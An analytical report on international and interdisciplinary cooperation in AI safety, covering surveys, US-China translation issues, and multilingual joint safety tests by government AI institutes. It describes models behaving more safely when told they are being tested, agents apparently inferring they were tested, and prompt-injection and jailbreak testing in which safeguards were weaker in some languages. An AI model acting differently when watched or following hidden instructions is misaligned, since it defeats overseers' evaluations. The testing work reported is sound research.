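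But researchers can publish side by side without working together. Roytburg and Miller point out that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They recommend joint tracks, mixed panels of reviewers, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. A strict requirement might produce token co-authors. The conference hosted a workshop on interdisciplinary collaboration, which DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes as meant to strengthen future work. The association is too new for anyone to know whether people who meet there go on to write papers together.

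Funders have more power to insist on joint work because they can make it a condition of a grant. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) describes BRAID, a British programme with £15.9 million over six years to bring the arts and humanities into work on responsible AI. Its team includes philosophers, lawyers, designers and specialists in how people use computers. BRAID shows that a public funder will pay for mixed teams, but its purpose is broader than joining safety with ethics.

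Even a joint grant can pay for two separate projects if half the team works on fairness, the other half works on alignment, and nobody examines how the two interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether some funders encourage confrontation. If some funders do, a small joint fund might achieve little while most researchers still depend on funders who favour one side.

### The case for separate fields

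Merging the fields could also do harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that forcing them together would dilute. Researchers who share training, conferences and funders may also share blind spots. For example, a safety team might test a hiring tool thoroughly without asking whether the employer should be using it, and an ethics team might not think to check whether the tool behaves differently when it detects a test. A merged field would probably also favour whichever side had more money.

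Confrontation can also be useful, because critics can expose assumptions that collaborators are too polite to question. Some disagreements are about values, so more contact would not resolve them.

But diversity is useful only if researchers in each field learn what the others have found. Otherwise, they may spend years rediscovering known results, or build a safeguard that causes a harm another field could have predicted. Often, a safety researcher designing a filter for toxic speech could prevent this by reading the work on how such filters treat minority groups and asking one of its authors to test the new filter. The fields wouldn't need to merge or even publish many joint papers, and very little of this exchange would show up as lower homophily.

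## Surveys and interviews on values and beliefs

Publication records show who writes papers together, but not why others don't. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone et al., 2020), written by five researchers based in Cambridge and Beijing, argues that mistrust owes more to misunderstanding, and less to real disagreement, than people usually suppose. It also argues that people who do disagree can often still work together. The paper disputes the common explanation that countries, especially China and those in the West, have such different values that they could never agree on what safe AI is.

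### Misreading each other

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for developing AI. Some English translations gave the goal as China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took this to mean that China would "dominate the industries of AI". Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", so the translators had to choose, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer "a primary AI innovation center", which leaves room for others. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, also insisted on the milder reading, according to Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, though a diplomat has an obvious reason to prefer it.

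Another example is China's social credit system. Scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues describe it as a patchwork of separate schemes, in which financial institutions give most of the scores, whereas Western commentators often describe it as a single score that the state gives every citizen.

Westerners also tend to assume that China has little interest in data privacy, although its government banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect personal data. But such bans restrain companies and are little evidence about how much data the state itself may collect. Chinese scholars pointed out that people in China, in turn, often treat the US as if it were the whole of the West, and so miss how different European privacy law is.

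The evidence base is small. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues relied on published work and a two-day workshop in July 2019. Its participants came from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions, although much of their argument concerns mistrust between the US and China. Many participants already worked on international projects, so they were probably more hopeful about cooperation than most people. Nobody measured how much of the mistrust came from misunderstanding. Researchers could test this by correcting a false belief, for example about social credit, for half of a large group and checking whether that half became more willing to work with Chinese partners.

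Polls show that Americans and Chinese people see China's ambitions differently. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 78% of Americans think China wants to play a dominant role in the world, while only 41% of Chinese respondents agreed in a 2025 poll. This gap fits the misunderstanding thesis, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken.

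Some misreadings may also last because people benefit from them, and better translations are unlikely to change those people's minds. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that he worried about people using the need to stay ahead of China to justify developing AI faster than would be ideal.

### Agreeing on practice without agreeing on principles

The second argument is that groups can support the same rule for different reasons, which philosophers call "overlapping consensus." This argument doesn't depend on how common misunderstandings are. For example, Western philosophies tend to give the individual a more central place in the world than Buddhism does, but people from both traditions support human rights. Similarly, one government might want to test whether AI models can help people build biological weapons because it values individual lives, and another because it values social stability. They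 could run the same test even if they disagreed about when a model should refuse a political question.

One objection is that rules acceptable to everyone may be too vague to mean much. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) examined a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world and found that many shared themes such as fairness, transparency and safety. But this was his own interpretation, and he notes that "fairness" might mean equal rights in one tradition and social harmony in another. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 include respect for privacy, dignity and freedom, yet, as Gabbott points out, China uses AI to watch its minorities.

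ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule supported by several traditions can be stronger than a rule supported by one. That seems right for rules specific enough that everyone can tell when somebody breaks them. Their example of the treaty banning nuclear weapons is less convincing, because no country that has nuclear weapons signed it.

They recommend joint research on where values really differ, better translation of key documents, exchange programmes for young researchers, and rotating major conferences among continents. Rotation would spread travel costs and visa problems more evenly.

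### What the public wants

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer better evidence on whether people in different countries want different things. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US, with at least 2,000 in each country, and asked how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Average agreement was above the midpoint of the scale in every country and highest in China, Britain and the US.

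They then showed people pairs of invented policies and asked which they preferred. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety first (roughly 56% versus 44%). The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

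Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but not by enough to rule out chance. They preferred national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. This is discouraging, because the US and China build most of the leading models. But it isn't good evidence of a clash of cultures, since neither public favoured international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with trade and environmental policy, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position.

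Chinese and American attitudes look further apart when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad. Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* The table compares their result with a 2022 Ipsos poll, which they cite in a forum post about their survey, and with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

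| Who answered | When | Question, in short | Share who saw more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at two elite Chinese universities | April 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% |
| Chinese respondents to Ipsos | 2022 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks? | 78% |
| American respondents to Ipsos | 2022 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks? | 35% |
| American adults | September 2026 | Will AI do more good than harm in your day-to-day life? | 34% |

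Only the two Ipsos figures come from the same question asked at the same time. The students are not typical of people in China. A person could also think AI will help society but make their own life worse. In an online discussion of the student survey, Corvino and Li's team said they had translated many questions from Western surveys to allow direct comparison, but acknowledged there is much less data from China. A reader still wondered how comparable the answers were.

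Even if the difference is real, it may not prevent agreement on safety. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, so people can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### What researchers expect

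There is less evidence on how AI researchers' views vary by country. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China said people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, or think it is years away. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI's abilities as AI systems improve themselves.) The professor thought Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Several people with German or British perspectives were also sceptical, and one PhD student contrasted this with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

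These remarks suggest that Chinese and European researchers may have more in common with each other on this subject than with Silicon Valley, but there are only a few of them, and the study calls its international comparisons speculative. Such beliefs matter for cooperation because a government that doesn't expect a catastrophe has less reason to accept the risks of helping a rival.

Differences in belief may also come from what researchers have read. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about basic ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning about these ideas makes people more worried, translations and courses could narrow the gap between countries. But it may instead be that people who are already worried read more about safety.

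Language can also hide agreement. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three prominent scientists who have spoken about the dangers, two of whom head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. It calls the assumption that China has no such debate "quite silly". The author chose the three partly because they are outspoken, so the profiles show that the debate exists but not whether most Chinese scientists share their concerns.

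### Public support for working with a rival

Pollsters have asked Americans in several surveys whether safety is worth falling behind China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question did not explicitly mention that the US might lose its lead by being careful.

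Other pollsters asked explicitly about the risk of falling behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in a Politico poll that September, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). The two polls differed in sample and date as well as wording, so wording may not explain all of the gap.

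In October 2026, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Respondents could call both goals important without choosing between them.

None of these questions is about working with China. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) comes closer. It reports a March and April 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 72% of whom answered six or higher on a ten-point scale when asked how much it would concern them if China led the world in developing and using AI. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above",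 but more than half of those who chose a specific arrangement picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

People who worried more about China were more likely to trust the US government or private firms, but this worry wasn't clearly linked to trust in a multinational partnership. People may therefore fear a rival and still support international control. However, the question didn't specify who would belong to the partnership, so some respondents may have imagined a group of American allies.

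Most Americans also support cooperation with China in general. A June 2025 survey by the Committee of 100, a civic group, found broad support for more cooperation on diplomatic issues that affect both countries, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). The support was bipartisan, according to Zhou's *Survey finds bipartisan support for Sino-US cooperation* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

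But support for cooperation falls when the subject is advanced technology. In a poll by American Compass, Americans preferred closer economic cooperation with China to a hard line by 66% to 12%, yet opposed selling China the most advanced chips. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a plurality thought American safety would be at greater risk from the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI than from rapid AI development in the US, although only a minority favoured rapid development.

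### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", as in food safety, and "security", as in national security. A Chinese translator could therefore have kept the same name for Britain's AI Safety Institute when it became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", which can make survey answers misleading. Suppose pollsters ask people to choose the most important goal for AI policy. In an English-speaking country, 40% choose safety and 30% choose security. In China, 70% choose *anquan*. If this is translated as "safety", the Chinese public appears to care much more about safety, although the two publics may have the same views. The word can also hide a real difference. If 70% in each country say AI safety is important, one group may be thinking of systems that escape human control and the other of fraud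 and leaked data.

The comparison between safety and innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment could be ambiguous if the Chinese version used *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Pollsters can reduce the ambiguity by describing an event, such as developers being unable to shut down an AI system, and asking people how much they worry about it.

In Chinese policy documents, the same word can cover loss of control, cyberattacks and content that the government considers a threat to political stability. Translating it as "safety" may make a document sound closer to Western concerns than it is, while "security" may make it sound more military. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warns that Chinese ideas of safe AI still differ fundamentally from Western ones, despite a growing belief among Western researchers that the two are converging.

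The ambiguity may help diplomats, because two governments can sign the same sentence while meaning different things by it. It is less helpful to people planning a joint test, who have to decide exactly what to measure. Existing tests are also a good way to learn what people mean. The newsletter Import AI describes a study in which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, and reports that the laboratory's concerns and findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The Chinese government's idea of *anquan* may be broader than this one laboratory's.

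ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend producing several high-quality translations of the most important documents, so that readers can compare them. They argue that English speakers need this most, because Chinese researchers usually read English but few Western researchers read Chinese. AI systems have since made rough translations easy to get, but there is still little expert commentary on what a term means in context or whether the drafters left it vague on purpose.

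### Whose values, and which East and West?

Even a perfect survey of the public might not measure the values of the people who set policy. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, accepts that cultures differ but thinks the main obstacles to global governance are political, including competition between states, nationalism and demands for national control over data and algorithms. Governments also don't always follow public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg note that American policy emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, whereas American respondents preferred safety and public authority.

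ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are deep, such as those over the individual's relationship to the state and over how closely civilian and military work should be linked. The second could easily block joint research. An American university might refuse to work with a Chinese laboratory that also works for the army, even if the laboratory's researchers share all its views on safety.

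But political conflicts don't always follow cultural lines. As of 2018, the US, Russia, Britain, Israel and France all opposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while China supported a ban on using them but not on developing them. Military interests explain this better than culture does. The Soviet Union and the US measured each other's nuclear tests despite sharply opposed political values, so different values don't by themselves rule out cooperation.

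Talk of "East" and "West" also hides variety within each. China, Japan and Korea have different philosophical traditions, and American and European ideas of privacy differ. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Indian respondents were closer to Germans than to Chinese respondents on international regulation. Within countries, people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. These people are also more likely to advise governments or run companies.

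### Interviews across disciplines

Researchers in different disciplines may also fail to collaborate because they disagree or don't know enough about each other's work. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about human research, which means collecting data directly from people through methods such as experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Six interviewees did mainly technical work, five studied AI's place in society, four worked on governance and two on moral questions.

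Most researchers in each discipline saw value in human research, but they disagreed about which methods produce good evidence. Technical researchers rated human methods lower than social researchers did and worked across disciplines less often. One technical researcher suggested that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A social researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale dismiss studies of ten people, although careful interviews with ten people can reveal a lot. Some of the scepticism is justified. A manager at a non-profit said that existing experiments on how people interact with AI were badly designed.

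Other barriers were mostly unrelated to beliefs about evidence. One interviewee said it was hard to connect people interested in human-centred AI with experts on it. A student whose supervisor cared only about technical performance planned to make a thesis on social questions look like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "'woman' research".

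Respondents rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as bigger problems than doubts about how useful or robust the methods were (1.2), on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). One planned study of how people interact with AI would have cost $300,000, while another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. A funder who wants the disciplines to work together may therefore achieve more by paying for human studies than by trying to change technical researchers' minds.

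Simply requiring human participants could backfire. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make a study look valid. For example, a developer might ask a few online volunteers whether a chatbot seems safe and present their answers as evidence that the chatbot won't harm someone in a mental health crisis. Reviewers who know little about research with human participants might accept this, particularly if a conference treats including them as an item on a checklist.

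The study provides little evidence about national differences, because more than 90% of the survey respondents were in North America or Europe and only one interviewee was in Asia. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 IASEAI conference, which attracts people interested in working across fields, and those who agreed to an interview probably already favoured human research. The divide may be wider among researchers who don't attend such events.

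### What people say and what they do

Bo and colleagues also asked researchers how often they used human methods and how much they would value using them. In every discipline, the ratings for value were higher than the ratings for use. The researchers may have sincerely valued these methods but found it hard to get the time and money to use them.

Polls about cooperation have the same problem. Americans who tell pollsters they support working with China on AI haven't had to share a model with a Chinese laboratory or face a security investigation for doing so. They may not care enough about the subject for it to affect their votes. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, and they have no competitive national elections in which to act on their views.

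Actions that involve risk or sacrifice are more informative than survey answers. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse video footage, and some of them resigned. Researchers in the US, Europe, Japan, China and Korea publicly supported them, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

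## Joint tests and shared evaluation standards

Governments in the International Network have tested AI models together three times since it was founded in November 2024. They had to agree on questions, divide the work and argue over grades. These tests are the closest thing to experiments in collaboration on AI safety. No institute did the same work alone for comparison, but the participants recorded in detail what went wrong.

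The first test was a pilot in November 2024. The US, Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to South Korea's safety institute, Korea AISI. The participants ran existing tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that testing in several languages was possible but that they needed to agree on methods.

### How the institutes divided the work

The second exercise ran until February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants tested whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages, and whether a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) could replace human graders.

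The participants first chose 699 prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned private information, and the rest dealt with violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, often by having native speakers correct a machine translation. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although the institutes translated only part of the set into some languages.

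Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers graded the same answers using a guide that Singapore had written. Canada's institute, for example, handled Cantonese and Farsi, while Kenya's handled Kiswahili. Singapore then calculated the discrepancy rate, the share of cases where the judge model and the human disagreed, and used the human grade in those cases.

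This arrangement required little trust, because the models were public and most of the prompts came from published collections. It also drew on people outside government. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names five Australian organisations whose researchers contributed. The weak point was replication, because only Japan and Australia ran the tests independently, in one language each, and the published results come from a single run per language.

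### Safeguards in ten languages

For both models, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. That share averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Developers have long since released better models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, the participants cared more about learning how to run such a test than about the scores.

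The averages also hid larger gaps. When Japan's institute ran its own test, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best of the other languages for one model and about 14% below for the other. A government that saw only the English results could not have known where the models were weak in its own language.

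### Why literal translation failed

A correctly translated prompt can still be a bad test. One prompt, meant to be an improper request, concerned copyright in the works of the poet T. S. Eliot. The Cantonese grader judged answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so the request was harmless.

Names also caused problems in translated prompts. Leaving them in English produced a mixture of languages that few people would type, but the models sometimes failed to recognise foreign names written in another script. When a Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model responded with a garbled biography of a film star, then switched to English and wrote about the actress Reese Witherspoon. It isn't useful to classify such an answer as safe or unsafe, so the institutes added a "not applicable"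 grade during the exercise.

Some models answered in the wrong language. One answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. The Farsi translations were formal, but people may well use informal Farsi with a chatbot, and the two differ substantially.

Instead of translating prompts, testers can write new ones for each country, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) does with native speakers who have lived in the country for at least 15 years. Local prompts are more realistic than translated ones, but they make scores harder to compare, because a gap between two countries may only mean that one set of questions was harder. Testers may therefore need some of each.

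### Refusals that do not sound like refusals

In English, a model that refuses usually says so at the start. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat "no", which the institutes attributed to ideas of politeness in those cultures. A Farsi answer might explain the subject first and decline halfway through, or offer a legal alternative without declining. When asked about creating malware, one model called it unethical in English but gave only general information about software development in Farsi. A grader has to decide whether the Farsi answer is a refusal, a misunderstanding or a change of subject.

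The judge model often misjudged whether an answer was a refusal. It generally missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning of the answer. Human graders counted 152 refusals among 400 Japanese answers from one model, and the judge found only 67 of them. But in Kiswahili, it counted more refusals than the Kenyan graders did.

Failing to recognize a polite refusal does little harm if the judge still marks the answer as acceptable, but missing a dangerous answer is worse. Among the same 400 Japanese answers, human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. The most common reason for disagreement across the languages was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often marked such answers as acceptable because of the warning.

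Overall, the discrepancy rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. It was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

The human grades were also an imperfect standard. Most languages had few graders, and the graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often. A French grader and an English grader gave different marks to similar answers about disabling copyright protection, because only the French grader thought the detail was enough to act on. In another case, a model explained how to make a fake video of a public figure but added a warning. The Cantonese grader marked this acceptable, as the guide required, but thought the rule was questionable.

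Even so, Vij and colleagues report that more than 80% of the differences between grades in English and grades in other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, rather than from the graders' subjectivity.

### When the grading error is larger than the gap

The judge model's errors matter a great deal when comparing languages. Suppose a model answers the same 100 dangerous prompts in English and in another language. The judge seldom passes an unsafe answer in English, but it passes half of the unsafe answers in the other language.

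| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, according to human graders | 90 | 84 |
| Unsafe answers, according to human graders | 10 | 16 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge passes | 1 | 8 |
| Safe answers, according to the judge | 91 | 92 |

Suppose a model gives 90 safe answers out of 100 in English and 84 out of 100 in a second language. If the judge makes no errors in English but passes 8 of the 16 unsafe answers in the second language, the scores are 90 and 92, and the less safe language appears safer. The comparison depends on whether the judge is equally good in both languages. If the judge also passed half of the unsafe English answers, the scores would be 95 and 92, which puts the languages in the right order but halves the gap.

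The Japanese results are close to this example. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, one model's score on those 400 answers would have been 90% instead of 80%. That error is as large as many of the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to detect.

### Testing agents

The same nine participants then tested AI agents in a third exercise, and the Network published the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). At least 33 of the 46 people named as contributors to the second exercise also worked on the third, which had 70 contributors. The participants acted on some of their own criticisms by using two judge models instead of one and keeping the judges' grades out of the main grading sheet.

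*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. Two agents worked in nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. There were about 1,500 tasks in all, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some were requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests, but with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent had to read. In a third group, the risk lay in the details, such as when the agent had to post tweets from a file and one of them contained a password.

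The agents used simulated tools, such as a program for sending email, that had to work in every language. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. The institutes had to agree on which parts of a program people in each country would normally translate. Canada's team left the tool names in English in the Farsi version. Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

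The pass rate in English was about 40%. Across the languages, one agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the other 14% to 35%. As in the second exercise, the models tested are old. The pass rates are also hard to interpret, because an agent could fail a harmless task just by being unable to complete it, which happened about 30% of the time in English.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian graders suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The graders expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's team concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

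The samples were also small, with each agent attempting 156 tasks per language. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's safety institute (published by ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. By the same reasoning, an agent that passes 40% of 156 tasks could score anywhere from about 33% to 48% on similar tasks.

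The judge models did worse than in the second exercise, though the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. One judge disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the humans but were stricter in Mandarin, so testers can't apply the same correction in every language. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

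### Faults in the test itself

Britain led the other part of the third exercise, on cybersecurity. The British and Australian institutes and the European Union's AI Office ran two models on two existing sets of hacking puzzles. All three started from the same settings, then each varied some of them, such as how random the model's output was or how much text it could produce before being cut off. Teams from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the records. Running tests together is a more demanding form of collaboration than grading, because everyone's software has to behave in the same way.

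In one set of hacking puzzles, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a fault in the test software, such as a missing file or a broken internet connection. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The percentages come from a search for key phrases in the records, so they don't prove that a fault caused every failure, and a better model might have worked around the faults. But a tester who looked only at the final scores would have mistaken some of these faults for a lack of hacking ability, and could have underestimated how dangerous the models were.

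The participants recommend trying out settings on a few tasks first, giving models enough room to finish, and checking that every task can be completed. Their report is inconsistent about one result. In the detailed results, making the output more random hurt Model E's performance and didn't affect Model F's, but the list of key findings and UK AISI's summary on its website swap the two models.

A later joint test had only two partners, Singapore AISI and South Korea's institute. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) announced the results, and Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed with a fuller report. The institutes gave agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, and looked for five kinds of data leak. Singapore AISI reports that an agent could complete a task correctly and still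 mishandle the data, so a test that checks only whether the task was completed would miss the problem.

### Models that know they are being tested

All these tests rely on the model behaving as it would with an ordinary user. Garg, Mitra and colleagues examined that assumption in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026). They gave four models different versions of the same requests, including one with no note and one with a note telling the model that it was in a formal safety test.

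The models refused harmful requests more often when they were told about the test. In the five Indic languages, refusals rose by 14.4 percentage points, from about 75% to 89%. In English they rose from about 78% to 88%, so the test notice removed the small gap between the languages. Refusals of harmless requests in the Indic languages also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%.

The notice also told the models that unsafe answers would count as failures, so it may have worked partly as an instruction to be careful. A milder comparison is more convincing. Garg and colleagues told the models in both versions that their answers were being recorded, but only in one version did they add that a safety team would review the answers. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 points higher in that version.

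A real test normally comes with no such notice, so the model has to infer whether it is being tested. A few agents in the third exercise apparently inferred that they were. One created a fake identity as asked, then wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly.

Garg and colleagues also found a problem with their judge model when they had native speakers, only one per language, check some of its grades. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the Indic languages but only 0.56 in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, the judge labeled the response a refusal, while the reviewer thought the tested model had complied. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, so the problem may come more from a few unclear requests than from the language itself.

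A second judge model agreed with the first at 0.88 in Telugu, about as well as in the other languages, so comparing the two models would not have revealed a problem. Two judge models can make the same mistake, and only a Telugu speaker could have caught this one.

Borderline answers are a common source of disagreement. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual people graded 3,000 answers, and their average agreement with a judge model was 0.64. Agreement rose slightly when small differences between grades counted for less than large ones.

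Garg and colleagues all work at one Indian institution and needed no foreign partners, because they and their coworkers spoke the languages. A country as multilingual as India can do much of this work at home. Joint testing adds most for combinations such as Kiswahili, Korean and French, because few institutes could find native speakers of all three among their own staff.

### From tests to standards

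After three exercises, the Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on eight broad principles, which are set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should decide in advance what they want to learn, report how uncertain the results are, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures.

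The first detailed guidance followed in July 2026. The Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, wrote it for organisations that test models they did not build. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer grades. It recommends using the same grading rules for every model, although testers may word the questions differently to see the best each model can do. It advises them to adjust the wording on one set of questions and keep a separate set, perhaps 20 to 30% of the total, for the final score. Otherwise they risk tuning the test until the model does well on those questions in particular.

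Several of the recommendations address problems that arose in the joint tests. They say testers should compare a judge model's grades with human grades on a representative sample, keep full records of the answers and the grading, and start with small runs to catch faults. NAAIMES drew on its members' work, but the American institute's draft guidance covers many of the same points, so it is hard to tell how much of the advice came from the joint tests.

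The guidance also leaves out a lot of what the members learned. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, or tests of agents, the subject of the third. It has no section on testing in several languages, despite the principle agreed in San Diego. It also doesn't specify how much disagreement between a judge model and a human is too much, so a tester whose judge model was wrong a fifth of the time could follow every recommendation and still publish a misleading comparison.

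Others are filling some of these gaps. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers who use judge models. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) discusses how to test a whole product instead of just the model inside it. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

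Shared standards could make international work easier in two ways. If an institute trusts the method behind another's results, it doesn't have to repeat the test, and fewer people need access to the model. Governments that won't work together could also run the same test separately and compare the results. That would be coordination rather than collaboration, but it would give them something specific to discuss. There is no evidence yet on whether the guidance has led to either, as it is voluntary and only a few months old.

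### Whose standards?

One objection, which has some basis, is that governments use standards to help their own industries. In a February 2026 statement about the Network, the American standards agency NIST (2026) said that the US institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement, and that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of the institute's efforts. The Network's guidance repeatedly refers readers to the American draft for details, and the testing programs it suggests, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore respectively.

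But somebody has to write the first draft, and borrowing from members who have already done the work is quicker than starting from scratch. Both programs are free to use. Advice to report uncertainty or keep good records doesn't favour any country's companies. Later guidance could be more contentious, particularly on languages. A standard that permitted English-only testing would save money for developers whose models are safest in English, and people who speak other languages would bear the risk.

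### Tests too sensitive to share

Another objection is that the most important tests, such as those on biological weapons, contain information too dangerous to publish. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by using public material, so they don't show that governments would share their secret tests.

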